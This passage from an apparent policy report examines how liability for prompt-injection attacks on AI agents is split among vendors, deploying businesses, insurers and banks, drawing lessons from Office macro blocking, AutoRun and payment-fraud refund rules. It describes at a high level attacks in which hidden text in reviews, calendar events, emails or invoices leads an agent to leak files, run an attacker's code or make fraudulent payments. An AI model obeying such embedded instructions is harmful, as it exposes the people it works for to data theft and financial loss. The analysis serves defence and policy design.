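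The two risks come closest to overlapping when a trade secret leaks, because OpenAI's agreement counts trade secrets as intellectual property. If a hijacked agent sent a client's secret formula to an attacker, the client might have an intellectual property claim. However, OpenAI excludes claims that arise from the customer's own content, which would include a formula the customer gave the agent. Anthropic similarly excludes claims that arise from data the customer provided.

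Vendors have a fair reason to treat copyright differently from prompt injection. Customers can't inspect a model's training data, so it makes sense for the vendor to be liable for it, and Anthropic's indemnity expressly includes training data. With prompt injection, the vendor controls how well the model resists an attack, and the customer controls what the agent can reach. This is a good argument for dividing the loss between them, but the standard indemnities don't cover losses from prompt injection at all.

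### A $2 million breach

Suppose the leaked tenancy files cost the software company $2 million in legal claims, investigations, notices and lost business. If the company pays the vendor $60,000 a year and the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the vendor would owe at most $60,000, unless an exception to the cap applies. The company would bear the remaining $1.94 million, or 97% of the loss, before any insurance.

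The result depends on the contract and on how long the company has been a customer.

| Situation | Most the vendor would pay | Least the company would bear |
|---|---|---|
| Customer for a year, standard cap | $60,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Customer for three months, standard cap | $15,000 | $1,985,000 |
| Negotiated cap of five times yearly fees | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |
| No valid claim against the vendor | $0 | $2,000,000 |

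The last row may be the most realistic, because a cap matters only if the company wins, and an "as is" clause removes most grounds for a claim. Anthropic also excludes lost profits, lost data and other consequential losses. If $700,000 of the $2 million were lost profits, the company could not claim that part even if the cap were higher.

OpenAI's exception for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care, could lift the liability cap. But gross negligence would be hard to prove against a vendor that tests its agents for prompt injection and keeps retraining them. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, although they limit liability only as far as the law allows.

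A large customer might get better terms. Clifford Chance suggests that businesses negotiate higher caps, wider indemnities and rights to audit the system, at least for expensive or custom-built agents. It doubts they can do this for off-the-shelf tools, but expects suppliers to offer more over time, as they did with earlier online software. It also warns that many contracts give customers no right to logs, a record of the agent's decisions or the supplier's help with an investigation. The software company would need all of these to explain the leak to its customers and to have any chance of proving the vendor was at fault.

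### What insurance might cover

Insurance could pay for some of the $1.94 million, depending on the type of policy. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, and a business would normally claim for stolen data under a cyber policy, so these exclusions have a limited effect on prompt injection losses.

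Cyber policies can also have gaps. If a policy covers unauthorised access to the company's systems, the insurer might argue that there was none, because the agent sent the files using permissions the company had given it. Cover for fraudulent payments may apply only if the fraudster deceived an employee, and here the attacker manipulated only software. Specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures, but the business should get written confirmation that their policies cover losses caused by a hijacked agent.

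Even a policy that clearly applies may not cover the whole loss. If the policy had a $1 million limit and no deductible, the software company would still bear $940,000 after recovering the most it could from the vendor. An insurer that pays can often pursue the vendor in the company's place, but it would face the same disclaimer and cap.

### Passing the risk further down

The software company can also try to pass the loss to its own customers. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects examples from companies that have added AI to their products. PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but the clauses it quotes are still striking.

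Docker, which makes tools for software developers, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Its customers must also cover claims that outsiders bring against Docker over an agent's actions. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence or misconduct. But its customers must review and approve what its agents do, and apparently must indemnify Splunk if they don't supervise the agents as required.

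If the software company copied Docker's terms, the property managers could end up with most of the $2 million loss. A large property manager might refuse to sign, while a small one might never read the clause. The tenants could still claim against the business that held their files. Secure Agentics adds that a British business which decides how its agent uses personal data must report a leak itself, whatever its supplier's contract provides. (The later section on European and British law covers these duties.)

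Websites can also use their terms to make whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors. JPMorgan Chase's terms do this, according to PromptArmor, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". A business whose agent pays invoices through a bank's website could therefore be responsible for a hijacked payment under both its AI vendor's terms and its bank's.

### Duties in developer terms and technical standards

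Companies that make apps for ChatGPT are covered by a different contract, OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which makes the developer "solely responsible" for its app. The developer must keep the connection to its service secure, promptly tell OpenAI about vulnerabilities or breaches it discovers there, and make sure neither the app nor the information it returns poses a security threat. It also indemnifies OpenAI, without limit, against claims related to the app. OpenAI promises reasonable security for its own services but caps its total liability at $100.

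Suppose a small company's app lets ChatGPT search restaurant reviews. A stranger posts a review with hidden instructions, the app returns it, and ChatGPT follows the instructions and leaks private information from the user's email. If the user sues OpenAI, OpenAI can argue that the claim relates to the app's response and ask the developer to pay. This and OpenAI's Service Terms make the developer responsible for the app and the user responsible for what they do with it, even though OpenAI's model mistook a review for an instruction.

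OpenAI can reasonably say that it doesn't write these apps and can't check all the text they return. The $100 cap also makes some sense, because developers join as independent businesses using OpenAI's platform and don't pay for the service as its customers do. But a review site can't do much either, because although it can remove invisible text, it can't reliably recognise every sentence that a model might treat as an instruction.

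The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools such as calendars and databases, has the same difficulty. *Tools* (2026), a part of the MCP specification, requires whoever runs a tool to check what goes into it, control access and "sanitize" what comes out. A tool's developer can't fully meet the last requirement if sanitising includes removing every prompt injection.

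The specification uses the weaker word "SHOULD" for human approval, which marks a recommendation. A person should always be able to refuse a tool's use, and applications should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and display what they are about to send. The protocol doesn't require any particular design, so the developer decides how to do this.

Draft text on the Model Context Protocol project's official website is firmer, requiring an application to get the user's explicit consent before using any tool. The project acknowledges in the same draft that the protocol can't enforce this. A request to use a tool contains the tool's name, the details of the task and some information about the software making the request. This information doesn't show whether a person approved the request, or whether the application asked anyone.

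The July 2026 version of the protocol gave developers more security work. Akamai, a security company that has acquired LayerX, argued that this version removes several older weaknesses but leaves developers entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries. For example, the protocol doesn't track sessions between requests, so if a shopping tool remembers a customer's basket, its developer should check on every request that the caller has permission to use that basket.

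A specification could matter in a dispute even though it isn't a contract. A customer might cite it as evidence that a careful developer would have asked for approval. Developers could therefore add approval prompts to protect themselves, even though people often approve harmful requests.

### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

A business can't repair a vendor's model, so it relies on the vendor to act when a researcher reports an attack. Vendors publish rules on which reports they will reward. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March that covers prompt injection by third parties if the attack makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules.

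The 50% threshold helps OpenAI's staff confirm a report and test whether a fix has worked, but attackers don't need a success rate that high. An attack that succeeds one time in ten and reaches 1,000 agents will hijack about 100 of them. OpenAI may still fix a less reliable attack without paying for the report, and it accepts some other reports of plausible and material harm. But researchers have less reason to spend weeks on an attack that is unlikely to qualify.

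Google also rewards researchers who seriously breach the defences around Chrome's agent, and Anthropic rewards some reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Anthropic accepted a report from Koi Security about prompt injection in three of Anthropic's official extensions for Claude Desktop, Claude's desktop app. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reported that the programme verified the flaws as high severity, scoring them 8.9 out of 10.

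Anthropic responded differently to LayerX, a browser security company that published a report on the same kind of extension on 9 February 2026. LayerX found that a calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. It counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks that Anthropic designs its product to withstand.

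Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it regards the extensions as development tools that run in the user's own environment, with permissions the user has chosen. A spokesperson added that the attack required someone to have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advised users to be as careful with these tools as with any other third-party software.

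That left users, and the businesses whose computers they work on, to deal with the problem. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* recommends not using such connectors on any system where security matters until better safeguards exist. This would work, but the business would lose the tools. Its security staff couldn't wait for a patch, as they would with an ordinary flaw, because Anthropic had not promised one.

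Anthropic's argument has some merit. A tool that can run any command is dangerous, and a user who lets it do so without asking for approval has removed an important protection. Anthropic may also have deliberately treated the two cases differently, since Koi's report concerned extensions that Anthropic itself published, while LayerX's concerned what can happen when a user installs several tools and Claude combines them.

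The comparison with third-party software is less convincing, because Anthropic distributes the extensions through its own marketplace and Claude selects which ones to combine. A user who installs a calendar tool and a tool for running commands hasn't obviously agreed to let a stranger's calendar invitation control the second tool. The user can remove either tool, but only Anthropic can change how Claude moves information between them.

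Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who reported the flaw, called for a "shared responsibility" model that specifies who must secure each part of an AI tool. Cloud computing companies already use such a model, in which the provider typically secures the data centre and the customer secures its own accounts and settings. A similar agreement for agents would help a business know which reports its vendor will act on, but the parties would still have to settle who pays when an attack succeeds.

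### The case for leaving duties with deployers

The strongest reason to give businesses much of this work is that they choose the agent's data and permissions. In the property example, the software company could have limited the agent to the file of the tenant whose email it was handling, so the same attack would have leaked one file instead of thousands. The vendor can't easily impose that limit, because it doesn't know how the company organises its records or which ones the agent needs. Clifford Chance likewise advises businesses to keep agents away from sensitive systems and irreversible actions, especially where the contract offers little protection.

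Vendors also charge the same rates to customers with very different risks. One business might spend $60,000 a year summarising public reports, and another might spend the same amount handling medical records. If the vendor covered every breach, the first business would help pay for the second's breaches, and both would have less reason to restrict their agents.

The cost of this cover depends on how often breaches happen. If a vendor had 1,000 customers like the software company and one of them suffered a $2 million breach each year, covering it would add $2,000 to each customer's yearly bill. If 50 did, it would add $100,000, which is more than the fee. So few attacks have been recorded that neither vendors nor customers can be confident which figure is closer, and this partly explains why vendors are reluctant to promise more.

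These are good arguments for making a business pay when it gave an agent access it didn't need. They are weaker when a business restricted its agent sensibly and lost money because the vendor's model followed an attacker's instructions anyway. The standard liability caps don't distinguish between the two cases, so businesses that pay the same fees face the same limit on what they can recover.

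## Office macros: a risk left to users for two decades and then taken back

A vendor can take risk back from its customers by changing the product, even if the contract stays the same. Microsoft did this in 2022, when it began to block macros in Office files from the internet. For most of the previous two decades, it had left users to judge which macros were safe. The block was practical because Office can switch off a file's macros and still display its text. An AI agent has to interpret outside text to be useful, so vendors can't protect it in quite the same way. But they could block some of its actions after it reads that text.

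### Documents that contain programs

A macro is a small program stored inside a document, usually written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). Companies use macros to adapt Office to their own work, for instance to stop staff from printing confidential documents by mistake. But whoever creates the file decides what the macro does and when it starts. In the 1990s, a macro named Auto_Open ran as soon as someone opened the document, as Ducklin explained in *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (2022). A macro can do almost anything an ordinary program can, including running other programs and opening network connections.

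Prompt injection resembles a macro attack in that the victim receives something to read that also contains commands. But macros are much easier to find. They are written in a programming language and sit in their own part of the file, so Office can tell whether a document contains any. A hidden instruction to an agent is ordinary language mixed in with the rest of the text.

According to Cluley's *Microsoft rolls back plan to block macros by default*, Microsoft helped start the macro virus problem by distributing an early example, Concept, on a CD-ROM. The best-known macro virus, Melissa, appeared in March 1999. When someone opened an infected Word document, the macro lowered Word's security settings and emailed the file to the first 50 people in the victim's address book. The FBI put the clean-up cost at $80 million. Police caught the virus's author within a week, and he went to prison,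 but he was fined only $5,000, so the organisations whose email systems he had disrupted bore the cost.

### From a warning to a button

Office 97 could show users a box asking whether to enable a document's macros. Microsoft conceded in *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* that the box's effectiveness depended on how familiar the user was with the document. A cautious user who disabled the macros in a genuine but unfamiliar file would break the file.

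Office 2000 was stricter and, by default, disabled any macro without a trusted digital signature. At lower settings it could still prompt the user, but O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* points out that Office could detect only that a macro was present, not whether it was dangerous. Many approval prompts for agents have the same weakness.

Macro viruses then almost disappeared. Virus Bulletin's *Macro malware on the rise again* (2014) attributes this to Microsoft's decision to disable macros by default, and mentions a researcher's complaint that younger colleagues didn't know how to analyse them. By November 2014 they were back. Office still disabled macros by default, but it now displayed a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button that ran them with a single click (Check Point Research, *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What it Means*, 2022). Attackers' documents typically gave a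 plausible reason for clicking the button, and sometimes included an arrow pointing to it.

The user study *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (2021) found that people made insecure choices without realising it, partly because they didn't recognise the warning as a warning. Office showed another message first, which got them into the habit of clicking, and they clicked again when the macro warning appeared.

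Microsoft already had a better defence by then. In March 2016 it reported that 98% of the threats to Office detected by its email protection service used macros. It gave company administrators a policy that blocked macros in files from the internet and stopped employees from enabling them from inside the document. But the policy was off by default, and a home user or small business without an administrator had to find and change an obscure system setting to turn it on. The protection therefore went first to organisations with security staff, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode did ten years later.

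Ducklin attributes the long wait to commercial motives. The security industry had urged Microsoft for years to let people install Office without VBA, or at least let them turn it off. Microsoft argued that reviewers and customers judge software by what it does when they first open it, so Office without working macros would look like a lesser product. AI vendors have a similar reason to ship agents with as many features turned on as they can.

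### How the block uses a file's origin

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros from the internet by default. The block relies on the Mark of the Web, a hidden label that Windows attaches to files from untrusted places, such as browser downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that the label records the file's origin as a number, the ZoneId: 0 for the user's own computer, 1 for the local network, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, Office blocks macros in a file marked 3 but not in one marked 2.

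When someone opens a marked file that contains macros, Office makes a series of checks:

1. If the file is in a folder that the user or an administrator has designated as trusted, the macros run.
2. If the macros have a digital signature from a publisher the computer trusts, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled macros in this same file before the change, they run.
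5. Otherwise, Office blocks them and displays a red bar.

The red bar has a "Learn More" button but no "Enable Content" button. Users can still read the document, and can run its macros by opening the file's properties in Windows and ticking "Unblock", which removes the mark. Microsoft left the choice with users but made it harder to run macros by accident. An attacker can write instructions for unblocking a file, as Ducklin predicted, but has to persuade the victim to follow several steps instead of clicking once.

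The checks also happen before any of the macro's code runs, so the code can't interfere with them. But they depend on the mark, which is sometimes missing. Disks in the older FAT32 format can't store it, and files that OneDrive's syncing program downloads don't have it.

### Two weeks of retreat

Microsoft introduced the macro block for preview users on 12 April 2022 and extended it to ordinary subscribers in June. In early July it withdrew the block without announcing this first. The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* reports that the withdrawal became known when a customer, Vince Hardwick, tried to reproduce the red warning bar and couldn't.

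Many of the complaints came from organisations that shared files through cloud services, including Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint. According to Ducklin's *Office macro security*, these organisations hadn't told Windows which outside servers to treat as their own, so Office blocked their colleagues' macros as if a stranger had sent them. One commenter warned Microsoft that small and even mid-sized businesses would "implode" if it went ahead, because they lacked the staff to manage the change.

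The retreat also had critics. Hardwick had just paid for a certificate to sign his company's macros. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, had estimated that about a quarter of ransomware attacks got in through macros, and he was more than disappointed. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decision a terrible idea. She had seen many attackers use macros against civil society groups.

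On 20 July Microsoft said it would resume the block, which returned a week later. The company had rewritten its instructions for users and administrators to explain what to do about files on SharePoint or a shared network drive. It announced no weakening of the block. The complaints described a real burden, but Microsoft evidently thought clearer instructions could relieve most of it.

### What attackers did next

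The security company Proofpoint reports in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's counts for VBA macros alone as just under 70 campaigns in the first month and just over 21 in the last.

These figures end before the block returned for good in late July, so they mostly measure how attackers reacted to Microsoft's announcements and the first stage of the rollout. They also include an older kind of Excel macro, XL4, which Microsoft restricted separately. They cover only campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers analysed by hand, so one busy criminal group can move the totals. For example, XL4 macros spiked in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more of them.

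IBM also found that spam carrying documents with VBA macros fell 93% in 2023 from the previous year, with almost none after late March. By then the block had reached all of Microsoft's main update channels for Word and Excel. Attackers had clearly lost interest in macros, but neither company's figures measure how many people they harmed by other means.

Attackers found other means. Proofpoint counted nearly 175% more campaigns using shortcut files or container files, which hold other files. Campaigns with Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675%, presumably from a very low start. Containers were useful because of a gap in the Mark of the Web. If a victim downloaded a disk image containing a spreadsheet, Windows marked the disk image but not the spreadsheet, so Office didn't recognise the spreadsheet as coming from the internet. Attackers could also leave out the macro and put a harmful program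 in the container.

In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?*, Wixey, at another security company, Sophos, reported the same move, including to obscure archive formats. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes attackers in May 2023 as still testing one technique after another, with no reliable replacement that everyone had adopted. This probably made attacks take more effort, especially for less skilled criminals, but it doesn't show that total losses fell.

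### AutoRun, a shorter case with infection figures

Microsoft had taken back a similar risk from users in 2011, and that time it measured infections. The risk came from AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program when someone inserted a USB drive. AutoRun made software easier to install, but malware such as the Conficker worm used it to spread between computers.

At first Microsoft left it to customers to disable AutoRun. Its February 2009 advisory came with a fix for the setting that turned AutoRun off, which had not worked properly on some versions of Windows (Microsoft, 2009). In August it offered an update that stopped AutoRun on USB drives, but customers had to find and download it themselves. On 8 February 2011 Microsoft began delivering the same update automatically.

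By May 2011, infections per scanned computer had fallen 59% from the 2010 rate on Windows XP and 74% on Windows Vista, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). The two systems had 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the Autorun change than in the three months before it, according to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011).

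Infections by this kind of malware peaked at about 1.8 million in June 2010, ten months after Microsoft first offered the update as an optional download. They fell to a little over 400,000 by May 2011, after Microsoft had sent the update to everyone. The timing suggests that changing the default did far more than offering the same protection to people who looked for it. Some of the fall may have had other causes, because the malware usually had several ways to spread. For the same reason, Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, declined to attribute any particular infection to AutoRun.

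Shostack, who worked on security at Microsoft, also explained that the company didn't call AutoRun a vulnerability because the feature worked as designed. In his words, "it's not a bug, it's a feature". Anthropic made a comparable argument in 2026 when it declined to fix the flaw that LayerX had reported in Claude's desktop extensions. Microsoft, however, still restricted AutoRun because attackers were misusing it.

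Microsoft also had a commercial reason to delay. Hardware makers had built AutoRun into their products, and a Microsoft manager told The Register that the company had waited until the industry agreed to the change. Microsoft left AutoRun working for CDs and DVDs, which attackers weren't using, and offered customers a tool to restore the old behaviour.

### Why Microsoft could do it, and whether AI vendors can

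In both cases Microsoft took on more responsibility for prevention, but it did not offer to pay for damage from attacks that still succeeded. Even the AutoRun advisory ended by disclaiming liability for any damages. Four conditions made it easier for Microsoft to take on this responsibility, and AI vendors meet only some of them.

Windows kept a fairly reliable record of where a file came from, and Office could act on that record without judging whether a macro was malicious. The software around an agent can also record origins, since a browser has the address of every page and an email program has the apparent sender of every message. But Office can use the record to block a macro before it runs, while a model can still follow an instruction in a page that the vendor has labelled as untrusted. The record can also be lost, as it was for files inside disk images. If an agent takes notes on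 a hostile page and returns to them a week later, the software may treat the notes as the agent's own work.

The change also affected only a small share of legitimate use. Most people never needed macros at all, and few needed them in files from the internet, although the July complaints suggest that Microsoft had underestimated how many did. Agents differ most from Office in this respect. Word still works as a word processor without macros, and users can still read a document whose macros are blocked, but an agent that couldn't interpret outside text could not summarise email, compare prices or enter a supplier's invoice. A vendor that blocked all outside text would therefore remove most of the reason for having an agent.

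AI vendors have more control over the defaults in their own products than Microsoft had. The macro block took nine months to go from the first preview users to the slowest business update channel, and it still doesn't apply to Office on Macs or phones. OpenAI could give a retrained model to all Atlas users in a single update. Vendors have less control over agents that developers build on their models, because the developer chooses the tools and permissions. A vendor can set safe defaults in its software development kits, but developers can change them.

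The last condition was public pressure, backed by decades of evidence of harm. Its effect is uncertain, since TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* notes that it was unclear why Microsoft acted when it did, and the company declined to comment. Pressure on AI vendors can work quickly, as when Microsoft revised its account of folder access in Windows within three weeks. But prompt injection has caused few recorded losses, so critics have less evidence to cite. Customers can also press for weaker protections, as they did in July 2022. Users will complain when an agent refuses to finish a job, but they are less likely to know when a protection has stopped an attack.

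### What vendors could block by default

Vendors can't stop an agent from reading outside content, but they can restrict what it does afterward. As with approval prompts, the software around the model has to enforce the restriction. To do this, it only needs to know where the content came from. It can record that the agent has read an email from outside, then refuse certain actions until the task ends or the user makes an exception, without having to decide whether the email contains an attack.

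The best candidates are functions that would do serious harm in an attacker's hands and that few ordinary tasks require.

| Function | Possible default after the agent reads outside text | What the user could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | No messages or files to new recipients, and no web addresses that the model has written itself | Get summaries and drafts, and send them personally |
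| Running code | No commands outside a sealed environment with no personal files or network access | Have the agent write and test code there |
| Paying | No new payees and no changes to a supplier's bank details | Have the agent prepare the payment |
| Deleting | No permanent deletion | Have the agent move files to a recoverable bin |
| Changing its own permissions | No changes at all | Change them on a separate settings screen |

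The measure in the second row would have prevented the calendar attack that LayerX demonstrated. The one in the last row would deal with Melissa's trick of lowering the victim's security settings to make later attacks easier.

In the accountancy example, the hidden text in the email might still hijack the agent, but the software would block it from sending the client files to an address the firm had never used. The employee would still get the summary. The block would also prevent some legitimate uses, such as a sales team's agent answering new customers automatically. A company could allow that for one mailbox with no access to its confidential files.

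Vendors have already built some of these restrictions, such as Google's check on web addresses and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which users must turn on. A narrower set of blocks would be easier to turn on by default. The vendor could first test them without stopping any tasks, recording how many they would have stopped, to avoid a surprise like Microsoft's in July 2022.

How a vendor handles exceptions matters as much as the block. If the agent shows an "Allow" button each time it meets a restriction, attackers can try to talk users into clicking it, as they did with "Enable Content". Making an exception should take a few deliberate steps outside the conversation, as unblocking a file does, and the exception should cover one recipient or folder rather than the whole function.

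Attackers would also look for whatever was left unblocked, and some attacks don't need a blocked function. For example, hidden text in an invoice email could make an agent add a fake payment task to its summary. The agent would only write the summary, and an employee who believed it would make the payment.

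## Payment fraud: how law moved losses from customers to banks

Microsoft took over the work of preventing macro attacks, but it never offered to pay for the ones that succeeded. Payment law goes further and makes banks bear some of the losses from fraud, even though nobody expects them to eliminate it. American law limits what a customer can lose to a thief, and since October 2024, British rules have made payment firms refund most people who are tricked into sending money to a scammer. It is much less clear that such rules protect a customer whose hijacked agent buys something, because the customer gave the agent the card.

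### What an American customer can lose

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were about as new as purchases by AI agents are now. Regulation E, which implements the act, covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's account. If a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the customer's share of the loss depends only on how quickly they report it.

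| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised payment | $500 |
| After those 60 days | The amounts above, plus everything the thief takes between the 60th day and the report |

In an example from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer notices that day but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer bears $50 of Tuesday's loss, which fell within two days of noticing the theft, and $450 of Thursday's, for a total of $500. If the thief had taken the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the customer would bear only $150.

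Carelessness doesn't raise these limits on a customer's losses. A customer who writes their PIN on the card still loses no more than $50 if they report the theft in time, and the bank can't use its contract to increase the amount. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment. AI vendors' terms are nearly the opposite, since they make users responsible for supervising the agent and leave them to find grounds for a claim.

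A separate rule, Regulation Z, limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also promise cardholders "zero liability", with some conditions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the bank that issued the card usually refunds the customer first, but network rules may let it pass the loss to the merchant's bank, which normally passes it to the merchant. The customer's bank therefore often doesn't bear the final cost.

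### Cash machines and the burden of proof

The best-known argument that such rules improve security comes from disputes over cash machines. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the security researcher Ross Anderson's survey of failures in retail banking systems, compares how Britain and the United States treated customers who denied making a withdrawal. In 1980 a New York court believed a customer over the bank's expert, who had testified that she must have made the withdrawal herself. In Anderson's account, American regulators then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud, and many banks installed cameras at their machines. British courts demanded less of the banks, so in practice customers had to show that the system was at fault.

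British customers could hardly do that, because the evidence was inside the bank. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, Anderson (2015) recalls serving as an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. Some banks had stored an encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. They also printed full account numbers on receipts. A criminal who knew one card's PIN could therefore replace its account number with a stranger's and withdraw the stranger's money, however carefully the stranger had guarded their own card and PIN.

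Anderson concluded that the side with the burden of proof has the stronger reason to improve security. The logic is convincing, but the historical evidence for it is fairly weak. He compared two countries that differed in many other ways, and banks kept their fraud records secret, so nobody could compare losses before and after the rules changed. Some of his evidence came from lawsuits, which tend to involve the worst failures. The cameras also support only part of his argument, since a camera helps a bank prove who made a withdrawal but doesn't make the PIN system safer. Anderson later noted that British banks had limited customers' liability for cash-machine disputes to £50, which narrowed the contrast between the countries.

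### Britain's refunds for people tricked into paying

Regulation E has a large gap. It covers payments that someone else makes from a customer's account, but not payments that a fraudster persuades the customer to make. In Britain, tricking a customer into making a payment is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. A victim might pay for a car that doesn't exist or transfer their savings to someone posing as their bank.

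British banks used to refund these victims under a voluntary code. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) replaced it with a mandatory rule on 7 October 2024. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains that the rule also made the firm that receives the money share the cost with the firm that sends it. Each normally pays half. This gives the receiving firm a reason to look for criminals among its own account holders, which the sending firm can't do.

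A victim can recover up to £85,000, and firms may choose to pay more. Firms can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, according to Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025). The rule covers only transfers between UK accounts and excludes most business payments. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that customers made about 269,000 claims in the first year, of which 188,000 were in scope.

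Up to March 2026, firms had returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost to scams covered by the rule, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). They returned £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter.

In July 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator published an independent evaluation by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which estimated that the policy had reduced APP fraud losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Firms were refunding 97% of claims within the rule. The share of all claims refunded, including those outside the rule, rose from 54% to 65%. After subtracting the firms' extra costs, Frontier put the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million, which it considered conservative.

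The firms with the most fraud before the rule improved the most. The PSR regards this as a clear sign that the incentives work, but firms with unusually bad figures one year often improve the next anyway. The evaluation also covers only the first year, and Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, before victims had reported many of the longer-running scams. Banks made the same objection, and their trade body, UK Finance (2026), pointed out that romance and investment fraud can take a long time to surface. The true fall in losses may therefore be smaller than £73 million.

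UK Finance also complained that only banks refund victims, although most scams start online or by phone. Banks could make a similar complaint about hijacked agents. If they had to refund every purchase an attacker caused, they would be paying for a weakness in a model they can't retrain.

### Whether refunds make people careless

The usual objection to refunds is that people take less care with money they expect to get back. If that is true, a refund rule increases fraud as well as moving its cost to banks. AI vendors could make the same argument about users who expect someone else to pay for the damage from a hijacked agent.

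In Britain, the PSR found no evidence of the reckless behaviour that some critics had predicted. It had earlier reported "no indication of people being significantly less cautious", as quoted in FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed*. In a PSR survey of more than 1,500 adults, victims who got their money back said they had become more vigilant, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*.

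The survey is the weakest of this evidence, because people tend to describe themselves as careful, and someone who has just been scammed may be more cautious whether or not the bank paid. The fall in losses is better evidence, but it doesn't isolate customers' behaviour, since customers could have become slightly more careless while banks became much better at stopping payments. The results do make it unlikely that carelessness rose enough to cancel out the banks' efforts, at least in the first year.

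The result may not carry over fully to agents. Scam victims have to take part in the scam, and the experience is unpleasant even if they get a refund. But a user can give an agent too much access with one click and feel no discomfort until something goes wrong. A refund rule for agents could address this by excluding grossly negligent users, as the British rule does.

### Is an injected purchase unauthorised?

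In the earlier example, a customer asked an agent for a $60 battery, and hidden text made the agent order a $900 laptop from the attacker's shop, which sent nothing. Suppose the agent paid with a debit card stored in the customer's account. Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The customer got no benefit, so the dispute would be about who initiated the payment and whether they had actual authority to do so.

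The bank would rely on an exception for people to whom the consumer gave an "access device", which the CFPB defines as a card, code or other means of access to the account. An older copy of the official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable for those payments unless they have told the bank that the person may no longer make them. The bank would argue that the agent is like a relative who was sent to buy a battery and bought a laptop instead. Software isn't a "person" under the regulation, but a corporation is, so the bank could say that the customer gave the card to the company running the agent.

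The customer would answer that the attacker initiated the payment and that the customer gave the attacker nothing. The same commentary treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device from the consumer through fraud. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* extend this to cases where a fraudster tricks a consumer into sharing account details. But here the attacker deceived the agent, not the consumer, and may never have seen the card number. A court would have to decide whether deceiving someone's agent counts as obtaining access from that person by fraud.

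The customer's argument is stronger when the agent was hijacked than when it misunderstood its instructions. People who lend a card to a relative choose whom to trust, and it is fair that they bear the risk of a bad choice. But a customer who chooses to trust an agent has not chosen to trust the owner of a web page it visits.

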